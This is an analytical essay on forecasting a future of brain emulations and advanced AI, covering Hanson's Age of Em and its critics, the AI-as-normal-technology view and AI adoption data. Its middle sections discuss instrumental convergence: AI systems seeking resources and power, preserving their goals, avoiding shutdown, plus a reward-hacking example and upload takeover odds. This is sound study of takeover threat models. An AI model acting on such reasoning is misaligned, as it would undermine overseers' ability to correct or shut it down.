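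Hanson guessed that 80% of uploads' jobs would be office work, which they could do in virtual reality without bodies. He also assumed that running twice as fast costs about twice as much over a wide range of speeds, so employers could pay for extra speed in the jobs that need it. In his example, a firm has 341 employees and every boss supervises four people. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings. One manager running 21 times faster could replace them all, and those meetings would no longer be needed.

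Fast minds also notice short delays. Light travels about 30,000 km in a tenth of a second, so a signal can reach someone 15,000 km away and return before a human would notice the wait. This range shrinks in proportion as minds get faster, to about 1,000 km at 16 times human speed, 15 km at a thousand times and one metre at 16 million times. Uploads who wanted to work together would therefore have to keep their hardware close. They could meet in virtual rooms, so they would avoid the traffic that limits the size of human cities. Hanson concludes that most would live in a few very large, dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the space.

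Hanson's best guess is that a typical upload would run at a thousand times human speed. An upload that ran much faster could work only with others nearby, because signals can't travel faster than light. If it ran much slower, its job would change before its career was over. This second limit depends on his forecast that the economy would double about every month, so uploads in a slower economy would have less reason to run fast.

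### Copies as workers and as families

An upload can copy itself to do one task and end the copy when the task is finished. Hanson calls such copies "spurs". His example is a plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. In fact, a thousand copies of him started work each morning, and each did a two-hour job. All but one then ended, and that one had the rest of the day off. The plumber remembers mostly leisure, although more than 99% of his waking hours, counted across all the copies, were spent working.

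It is hard to stay friends with short-lived copies, because the next copy will not remember yesterday's conversation. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, whose members work, socialise, and end or retire together. A retired team that can't afford to run at full speed can run at a hundredth of the speed for a hundredth of the cost.

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects clan members to trust one another more than family members do now, which would make clans useful to lenders and courts. A bank might refuse to lend to an upload if another member of its clan had deliberately defaulted. A court might fine the whole clan for what one copy did before it ended, which would give the clan a reason to watch its members. Hanson also describes a way to check a claim without revealing the secret behind it. If a president claims to have good reasons for a war but can't disclose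 them, the president and a doubtful citizen could each send a copy into a sealed computer. The president's copy would explain the reasons, and the citizen's copy would send out only a yes or no before both copies ended.

Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of a few hundred extremely productive people. He uses studies of productive people today to predict that uploads will tend to be clever, hard-working, married and religious. He rightly calls these predictions weak. Married people may earn more today because of how employers treat them or how couples divide housework, and these reasons might not apply to uploads. The deductions about delays and hardware costs don't rely on comparing uploads with productive people today.

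### Docile workers and edited minds

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, accepted for the sake of argument that there would be cheap uploads, but said that Hanson's reasoning from there "simply isn't very rigorous". In his review for Econlib, he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who would serve without complaint, and why owners wouldn't threaten uploads with pain.

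In an exchange with Caplan published by Econlib (2016), Hanson pointed out that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. Caplan answered that the research on motivation deals with workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. He added that slave owners in the past often combined threats with rewards because they knew little about how much each slave could produce. An owner who set high quotas without that knowledge would have had to punish many slaves to no purpose. The owner of many copies of one person would know much more accurately what each could do, and so could rely more heavily on threats.

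Caplan had found a gap in the evidence, but the Soviet bomb doesn't fill it, since nobody knows how fast the same scientists would have worked for money and fame. Hanson also replied that slavery brings little profit when free workers already accept wages near the cost of keeping them alive. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first uploads would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless somebody scanned people against their will. This makes slavery less likely at the start, but thieves could still get hold of a volunteer's later copies, as Hanson had warned.

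Caplan estimated that 90% of the book's details would be wrong if he was right about docile slaves. He lowered the figure to 80% after Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, gives Hanson's count of the verdicts. Of 23 passages, Hanson set aside four as misreadings, quibbles or cases that Caplan said he couldn't judge. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%, but six of these disagreements depended on his view that uploads would be robot-like. Without them, he would have disagreed with just under a third. These figures measure one critic's agreement, and nobody can yet check who is right, but they show how much of the detail depends on a single premise about whom employers would copy. Caplan noted that economists have no standard theory of how employers would choose. Hanson reasoned from today's most productive workers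 and Caplan from slaves, so both had to use an analogy where Hanson's method calls for accepted theory.

Hanson hoped that uploads would leave humans alone, as working people today leave pensioners alone. Caplan also used Hanson's estimates of how fast uploads would run to argue against this hope. If each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in one human year, the chance for that year would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. After a public debate that autumn, he commented on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year at 30% at most.

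On Slate Star Codex, Alexander doubted that uploads would stay human for long, because employers might edit them. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and in an upload they would have no bodily side effects. Software could remove sexual desire, or give a boss control of the part of a worker's brain that produces pleasure. Researchers could test each change on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went mad. Alexander expected this to produce workers who thought only about their task, and he saw almost no interesting difference between their economy and one run entirely by algorithms. He also noted that Hanson's uploads adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and that Hanson has promoted such markets for decades. Competition may favour efficient institutions, but forecasters can easily assume that the institutions they like are efficient.

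Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that human traits are useful at work. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind finds hidden problems, and people who focus only on the task often lose out to those who build relationships. He doubted that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, would produce more on drugs that stopped his mind from wandering. He expected competition to repair and adapt human minds rather than discard most of what is in them. He limited this prediction to the early upload era and gave no assurances about the long term.

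Whether existing social science would apply to uploads depends on how long people would remain unable to edit them. A reader named Tom West wrote on Econlib that he couldn't imagine anyone emulating a brain without understanding its parts much better than we do now. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that one could remove while leaving the rest working. That is true today, but Hanson expects the upload era to last a year or two by human clocks. At a thousand times human speed, that is one or two thousand years of research, with unlimited copies to experiment on. His uploads can remain human for the whole era only if brains are very hard to understand even under those conditions.

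### Resources from space

Stuart Armstrong raised a different difficulty in *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?*. He had argued elsewhere that decent automation would make it easy to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun. Copyable uploads could provide that automation. If they gained such resources soon after they appeared, society might change too much for Hanson to assume that present economic conditions would continue. Armstrong acknowledged that unforeseen friction might make everything take longer than expected. A commenter questioned whether uploads would remove more than a small part of the difficulty of building a sphere.

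When an audience member at Hanson's talk suggested that solar energy could make every upload rich, Hanson answered that the population would grow until wages were back at subsistence, unless strong global controls prevented it. In the lawyer example, cheap energy would lower the running cost of $2,000, and cheap materials would lower the hardware cost of $100,000. Investors would then make more copies until the wage again only just covered the cost of running one. Hanson also thought there would be little interest in space in a fast-growing economy. If money invested on Earth doubles every month, a year's voyage to Mars has to compete with an investment that grows about 4,000-fold.

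The wage argument therefore still holds in a society with a Dyson sphere, but Hanson's description of daily life may not. He places uploads in a few dense cities, which assumes that they stay on Earth. His remark about Mars also fails if growth on Earth slows for lack of energy or room, since space would then become the better investment.

### If AI comes first

Hanson's full scenario requires uploads to arrive while AI is still weak. In the book, he expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability at that point. Researchers with at least twenty years in the field had typically told him that it had come 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years, with no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander objected that Hanson had preferred these conversations to large surveys, in which AI researchers generally expected human-level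 AI within fifty years. Alexander added that engineers usually succeed without copying biology, as they did with the first aeroplane, which did not flap its wings.

AI has since advanced much further than emulation, which favours Alexander's view. Hanson had considered this possibility from the start. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at a competitive cost, and that it was particularly hard to see past that point. He advised people to own assets that keep their value when wages fall, whether uploads or AI came first. In his 2016 reply to Alexander, he claimed more expertise on the consequences of his scenario than on its likelihood.

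In the 2012 talk, Hanson separated the predictions that hold for any machine that can replace workers and be copied from those that require emulated humans. The first group includes falling wages, fast growth, and workers who can travel as data and last indefinitely if someone pays for their upkeep. The predictions about clans, love affairs, copied teams of friends and the religious workaholics require human minds. The argument from volunteers does too, because a company can train an AI system without anyone's consent.

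The wage argument doesn't require AI systems to be willing to live on a low wage, as it does uploads, because the owner of an AI system decides how many copies to run. But the condition about competition matters more. Hanson noted that a family of uploads might limit its numbers to keep its price up, and that sellers of trained uploads might charge well above running costs to recover the cost of training. A few companies that owned all the best AI systems could do the same, and wages would then fall only as far as the price they chose.

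Uploads that arrived after strong AI would enter a labour market that AI had already changed. If an AI system did the contract lawyer's work for 3,000 dollars a year, an upload that cost 22,000 dollars a year to run could not earn enough from that work to cover its costs. Someone might still make one to live longer or to preserve a dying relative, but would have to pay for it out of savings.

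## The view that outcomes and limits can be foreseen but not the path

Hanson can describe uploads in detail because he assumes that they stay human. Other writers look for claims that would hold even for minds quite unlike ours. They accept Vinge's point that nobody could follow such a mind's reasoning, but they think a forecaster may still be able to predict the outcome it will reach, or at least what it could never do.

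### Chess against a stronger player

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, uses Deep Blue to illustrate Vingean uncertainty. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did, but the stronger the program became, the more confident they could be that it would win.

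Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. If a machine that picks moves at random replaced Deep Blue, her forecast of the next move would stay the same, but she should now expect the machine to lose. A strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder, whereas one by Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason she missed.

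A reader commented under the Arbital entry that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second without a break would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. A forecast of a superhuman mind made this way would be finished long after the event.

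The principle also fails in very simple games. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that people who know the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player. The game is no longer simple if, in another of the entry's examples, the machine gets a radio signal out and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. In the real world there are many such moves, and people may fail to recognise a good one even when they see it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cool house would understand a plan to bring in cold river water. She would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because she would not know the physics that makes it work. But if she knew that people a thousand years later would want cool houses and be very good at engineering, she could predict that they would have them.

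### Whose goal?

Forecasts of this kind depend on knowing the agent's goal and knowing that it can overcome any opposition. In chess, the rules define the goal and past games show how strong a player is. Nobody has comparable evidence about a future superhuman mind, although its designers might know what goal they had tried to give it.

A whole society is harder still to predict, because it may not have a goal. Suppose a farming company, a city and a power firm share a river, and each has a very capable AI system to look after its interests. The farm's system aims for high yields, the city's for cheap drinking water and the power firm's for a steady flow through the turbines. A forecaster might be confident that each will do as well as its bargaining position allows, but she could not say how high the river will be in August, because none of the three aims for a particular level. The low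 wages Hanson predicts are likewise a result that nobody aims for.

Vingean uncertainty therefore helps with forecasts about society mainly when a single agent can decide the outcome, or when nearly everyone wants the same thing. None of the three users wants the dam to burst, so they will probably prevent it if they can.

### Means that serve many goals

Sometimes a forecaster can predict what an agent will try to get without knowing what it ultimately wants. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. For example, he expected such systems to try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

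Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the idea *instrumental convergence*. In his version, some means would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he gave the example that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

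A machine whose only final goal is to calculate more digits of pi will calculate no more if somebody switches it off, and fewer if somebody gives it a different goal. It will get further with better reasoning, better technology, and more energy and matter. Bostrom's five convergent means are therefore self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The same reasoning applies to many other final goals. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on using resources to check that there really were 32, so long as it had no better use for them.

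Bostrom presented convergence as one of three ways to predict a superintelligence's behavior. If its designers manage to give it a particular goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it began as an upload, it may keep the original person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Convergence can still help when neither of these does. Bostrom thought it would become more useful as agents became more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. On this point greater intelligence makes prediction easier, whereas Vinge expected it to make prediction harder.

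The forecast holds only if the agent has fairly stable goals that extend into the future and chooses its actions by how well they serve those goals. The means must also be worth the effort and resources they require in the agent's actual situation. Bostrom gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs much. He added that rivals of similar power might already have taken the resources, and that nobody yet fully understood how such rivalry would change the argument.

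### Objections to the convergence forecast

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a means can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help him with most of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that an agent may want some power without wanting enough to take control of humanity, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

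*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that convergence scenarios usually give an agent one overriding goal, whereas real minds have many values and must compromise between them, as a dieter does when hungry. But having many values doesn't by itself prevent convergence. An agent that cares about pi, music and gardens could use more energy for all three. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because some of his values count against it. A forecaster would need to know whether the agent has values like that and how much weight they carry.

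Several researchers have tried to prove convergence mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021, and it relies on counting. In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down or keep running and then settle into any one of three other states. If its designers assigned values to the four states at random, shutting down would be the best option only one time in four. Turner's group proved, roughly, that for most ways of assigning values to states, an agent does better to keep more options open, and so to avoid being shut down.

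Thorstad answers with Dreamland, an invented place where a machine does only harmless things, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state in the simplified case with a Dreamland of 1,000 states. By the same counting, one of those states would be the best option 1,000 times out of 1,003. If the counting predicts behaviour, engineers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But if a sophisticated machine would see that the 1,000 states are much alike, counting them doesn't predict what it will do. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a random reshuffling of them.

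This is a serious objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, since designers don't assign values at random. They sometimes assign them badly, though. In one of Thorstad's examples, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head. He replies that such failures come from very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a reply in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do during a long task with real opportunities to act.

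Other philosophers accept part of the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that even agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance and would tend to preserve their desires. They would also favour keeping options open, but as Thorstad reports, Gallow doubts that this means disempowering humans, since an agent that did so would have fewer others to deal with. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects even the preservation of goals. It argues that a machine that drops the goal of making paperclips no longer has that goal, so it has not neglected a means to any goal it has. The paper is about what rationality requires, while a forecaster needs to know how the machine will behave. If a machine ranks its options by how many paperclips each will produce, it will rank letting someone reprogram it low, whether or not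 rationality requires it to.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. He proves that power is a convergent goal in several senses, but also that positions can't always be ranked by how much power they give an agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the other, it can choose one outcome to have a 1 in 4 chance, and each of the rest then has a 1 in 12 chance. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to be satisfied in the first position, but has an 11 in 12 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1 in 9 chance in the first position and a 1 in 4 chance in the second. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't tell which position it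 will seek.

The problem disappears near absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve whatever goal it had. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts much less about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things people want, such as a quiet private life. Convergence is therefore most useful for forecasting what a single dominant mind would do. For a society of many agents, it can predict little more than the direction of a change. For example, AI systems with long-term projects would probably increase demand for electricity and computers, but convergence can't be used to estimate by how much.

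### The track hypothesis

In an earlier mailing-list post, *Attractors and Values*, Bostrom (1997) proposed the *track hypothesis*, which holds that a civilisation like ours has only one or a few long-term courses open to it. Once it is on one of them, it is unlikely to leave, and it moves towards an end state, or attractor, that many different histories would share.

He illustrated this with a story that he called somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions appears, A or B, and is so good at winning and keeping converts that it takes over the planet. Its followers then turn as much of the universe as they can into whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of written prayers. A historian could predict that the universe would end up full of prayers to one god or the other, but not the date of the takeover or the order in which countries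 converted.

Bostrom supports the hypothesis by arguing that better technology lets people do more of what they want, and better understanding lets them foresee the consequences. They will also become able to change their desires to fit their deeper ones. The world will therefore, he argues, come to match the deepest desires of its most influential agents, and if there are only a few such desires, there are only a few possible end states. His list of candidates included maximum pleasure, maximum reproduction, an average of what present humans want to want, and annihilation, which could happen without anyone valuing it.

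In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom applied this view to superintelligence. He wrote that, unless somebody made a serious mistake, a superintelligence would have its creators' values and the technology to make the world conform to those values. One could then argue that predicting the distant future only requires working out what the creators will value.

If designers can easily give a superintelligence goals they did not intend, the list of possible end states is no longer short, and knowing the designers' values doesn't show which one will come about. In 1998 Bostrom thought a superintelligence might want nothing but park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. By 2012 he thought it was probably easier, technically, to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare. The argument also assumes that influential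 people ultimately want only a few things. If they bargain over many values, the result may be a compromise that maximises none of them.

Bostrom himself pointed out that forecasters might know the winning value and still know little about the world. If that value were pleasure, they would have to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most of it, which might be very hard. The best arrangement could be a few enormous minds or a vast number of tiny ones, and nobody could say whether there would be anything like a city, a family or a job.

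He was more confident that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space in every direction, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The 2012 paper argues that once somebody has designed a probe that can travel to another star and build copies of itself there, a single launch is enough to start colonising a large part of the observable universe. Because this takes so few resources, even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to do it. It could use what it gained to defend the planet or to calculate how best to run it. Expansion would stop only when the growth of the universe had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

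Bostrom made this prediction for a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he listed exceptions. For instance, it might have a final value that forbids certain technologies, or fear that a technology would help rebels if its rule broke down. Astronomers have found no sign of such a colonising sphere, which could mean that no civilisation near enough to see has reached this stage, or that those that reached it chose not to expand. The prediction is also little use for foreseeing life on Earth. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and the prediction would hold whatever happened to the people on Earth.

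### What no technology can exceed

In his 1998 comment, Michael Nielsen suggested studying what even a dominant AI could not do. He argued that people can learn a lot about the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies will be. One of his examples was Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, which implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. This is a strong reason to think that nobody will ever send a signal faster than light.

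Known physics can also imply limits that nobody has noticed. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's mind depended on the exact quantum state of the brain, nobody could copy it, and Hanson's economy of copies would be impossible. But most neuroscientists think the mind depends on coarser things, such as connections and chemistry, which a scan could record.

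Nielsen took another example from the theory of computing, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which someone receives a short description of an enormous logic circuit and has to work out its output. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve the worst cases efficiently as the descriptions get longer. Nielsen wrote that this was also true of quantum computers, but this has not been proved. Greater intelligence could not get round the theorem, although a superintelligence might rarely need to solve the worst cases. Nielsen admitted that such constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

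Eric Drexler, whose molecular-scale computers Hanson borrowed, took the opposite approach, which he called *exploratory engineering*. He designed machines that nobody could yet build, using only known physics and allowing large safety margins wherever his calculations were uncertain. He did not expect anyone to build those particular designs, but if a cautious design would work, later engineers who know more should be able to do at least as well. The design therefore sets a minimum for what technology can eventually achieve.

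Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had done something similar for space travel. In 1903 he published calculations showing that liquid-fuelled rockets could leave the Earth, 23 years before anyone flew one. He could not have worked out from his equations that the Soviet Union would launch the first satellite, or that drivers would one day use satellites to find their way. The method also fails if the designer has overlooked something. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that Drexler's molecular machines could not put atoms where he wanted them, because the tools would be too big and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not work the way Smalley described, and nobody has settled the matter by building such a machine.

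### How many minds could the Sun support?

Physics limits the number of minds that could run on the Sun's energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough for about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second at that temperature. If running one mind takes 10^18 erasures a second, the Sun could support at most about 10^29 minds, or more than 10^19 for every person now alive.

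The number of erasures per mind is a guess, and if the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the ceiling is a thousand times higher. Colder computers would also raise the ceiling, since the same energy erases ten times as many bits at 30 kelvin as at 300 kelvin. But cold surfaces give off heat slowly. A shell around the Sun that radiated all the Sun's energy at 300 kelvin would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 kelvin the radius would be a hundred times larger, far beyond the orbit of Neptune.

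The bound would not apply to reversible computing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Such a computer avoids the minimum energy use that Landauer calculated for erasing information, and the more slowly it runs, the less energy each step uses. It would still have to erase some bits to correct errors. The figure of 10^29 is therefore an upper limit only for minds on computers that erase information as they work, as nearly all present computers do.

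Hanson's tiny uploads give a minimum to compare with this maximum. Each would use about 16 watts to think 260 times as fast as a person, so the Sun's output could run about 6 × 10^27 minds at human speed, roughly a twentieth of the maximum. The two figures are this close partly because of the guess about erasures. The minimum also assumes that Drexler's computers would work, that Hanson was right about how much computing a brain needs, and that someone could collect all the sunlight.

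Neither number is a forecast, since a society that could run 10^29 minds might prefer to have ten billion. But a ceiling does limit how long rapid growth can last. Suppose there are a billion uploads and their number doubles every month, as Hanson expects the economy to do. They would reach the ceiling after 67 doublings, or about five and a half years. If reversible computing raised the ceiling a millionfold, the growth could continue for only another 20 months. Unless the uploads found another source of energy as large as millions of Suns, monthly doubling would have to end within about seven years, regardless of their goals or intelligence.

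## The view that change will be slow enough to follow

Known physics would allow an economy to double every month for several years. Some writers doubt that growth will come anywhere near that rate, because even very capable machines have to work with people, institutions and materials that change slowly. If they are right, nobody has to foresee the whole transition. People can watch the early effects and correct their forecasts, much as a government adjusts its pension plans while the population ages.

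### Surge and resistance

The philosopher Max More and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford both made similar arguments in their 1998 comments on Vinge. More was sure that AI would eventually reach the human level, but he doubted both that superintelligence would follow almost at once and that it would then transform the world within days or weeks.

More noted that human-level minds already exist in humans, and that cognitive scientists have not yet produced a smarter one. A single fast AI can do a lot of research, but so can a community of people who divide the work. He thought speed would make little difference without better ideas about intelligence. He conceded that millions of fast minds working together would make impressively swift progress, but still expected no sudden break with the past. That is a large concession if minds are easy to copy, because a company with one such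 mind could soon run millions.

More's second argument was that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and would have to wait for the results of experiments and deal with companies that make decisions slowly. If a new battery takes one year to design, two to test and three to bring into production, an AI that designs it in an afternoon shortens the wait from six years to about five. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose, because they first had to redesign their procedures. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought its speed would depend on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed everyone else.

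Benford wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. In physics, an ideal circuit with no resistance, driven at exactly its natural frequency, would build up current without limit, but any resistance keeps the current finite. In society, the resistance would come from breakdowns, power failures and hostile people. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said he had never claimed otherwise. But a circuit with very little resistance can still carry an enormous current, so the outcome depends on the amount of resistance, which Benford did not estimate.

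Benford also thought that minds humans could no longer follow would still need physical supplies and protection, and would have to deal with the rest of humanity to get them. Vinge disagreed, because he expected such minds to have their own infrastructure soon. Today's debate is still largely about whether such minds would depend on the rest of humanity.

### Four stages

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the most developed version of the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades. They divide this process into four stages and illustrate them with software.

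Researchers first improve the underlying models. Companies then turn the models into products, such as agents that write and test code. Early adopters learn how to use the products. Many programmers, for example, at first accepted almost any code a model produced, and later worked out more careful methods. In the last stage, whole organisations rearrange their work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says this stage takes decades and has barely begun. He speculates that firms might stop buying software made for millions of users and have agents write their own, and that software companies might then not be needed.

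Each stage has its own delays. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* mention researchers who crowd around the same ideas, products that work in demonstrations but are too unreliable for daily use, users who need time to learn, and laws that need changing. Slow adoption also holds back invention, because once AI has learned what it can from the internet, it has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

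Narayanan's main historical example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first put an electric generator where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The gains came when they realised that electricity could carry power anywhere on the floor, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This took about forty years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

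Narayanan's group has also measured one current obstacle, the unreliability of AI agents. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks. It may always succeed at the same 70%, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks, or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. Most tests give both agents the same score. The group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, using two sets of tasks and ten to twelve measures of reliability, including whether an agent gave consistent results and whether it could tell when it had failed. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

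The theory predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of the theory. Data on use and output are therefore much better evidence for or against it than test scores.

### Adoption and output so far

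The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, in answer to the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. But a firm can answer yes whether it uses AI to draft one letter a week or to handle all its customer service.

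Large firms are moving faster. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. That flat share is weaker evidence of slow change than it looks, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

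Software is a more direct test because researchers can compare the code people write with the programs they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) offers an explanation. It divides the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing the software and answering for its faults. AI mainly speeds up the writing, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. If writing became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a project of 100 days would take about 79, and an engineer could release about 27% more, close to the 30% the researchers found. The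 match may be luck, since the one-third is a rough figure and coding activity is not the same as coding speed. Still, if the other two-thirds of the work took as long as before, even instant coding would raise output by only half.

Evidence on jobs is mixed. In March 2025 New York added a box to its official layoff notices for companies to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none ticked it, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes from the same essay. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, though, and layoff notices don't cover people whom a firm never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. So there may be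 far fewer openings for beginners even without a wave of layoffs.

Revenue has grown much faster than one would expect from most of these figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly its current monthly revenue times twelve, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it close to $70 billion in September 2026, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Reuters, citing a single source, put the figure for OpenAI's rival Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

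If these reports are right, the two companies together earn about 0.1 per cent of world output. If their revenue tripled every year, it would approach 10 per cent after four years. People can draw opposite conclusions from these figures, depending on whether they look at the present size of the revenue or its growth rate. Nobody can tell from the figures so far whether such growth will last.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mistaking access to AI for use of it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. These figures describe 2023 to 2025, and the share using reasoning models rose quickly once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal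 Technology, agreed that many statistics exaggerate adoption but replied that AI revenue has grown faster than almost any before it. Customers who pay more each month are presumably using the product for something, even if their profits do not yet show it.

According to older survey figures in Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The slides give a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about a quarter more productive. The gain for the whole economy could therefore grow severalfold without better models if people used existing ones for more of their working hours.

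### If AI does the adopting

Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could help redesign the workplace by reading a company's records, planning the new organisation, writing the software to connect it with the old one and training the staff. This would speed up the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slowest. In 1998 Vinge similarly expected new technology to be so superior and so easy to install that firms would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in older equipment.

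Hanson's uploads would need even less reorganisation. An upload of a contract lawyer would know how to do a lawyer's job in the firm as it is. It could read the same files, attend the same meetings by video and learn from its colleagues. Narayanan argues that AI agents will fail as drop-in replacements for workers, just as electricity failed as one for steam. That comparison applies less to uploads than to present AI, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

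New companies could also avoid the problem. Suppose an established insurer needs fifteen years to reorganise its claims department around AI. A rival that starts with AI systems and ten employees has nothing to reorganise, and needs only capital, a licence and customers. Electrification took decades even though new companies could build electric factories from scratch. But a new factory needs a building and machinery, whereas a firm that works entirely with information can expand by renting more computers.

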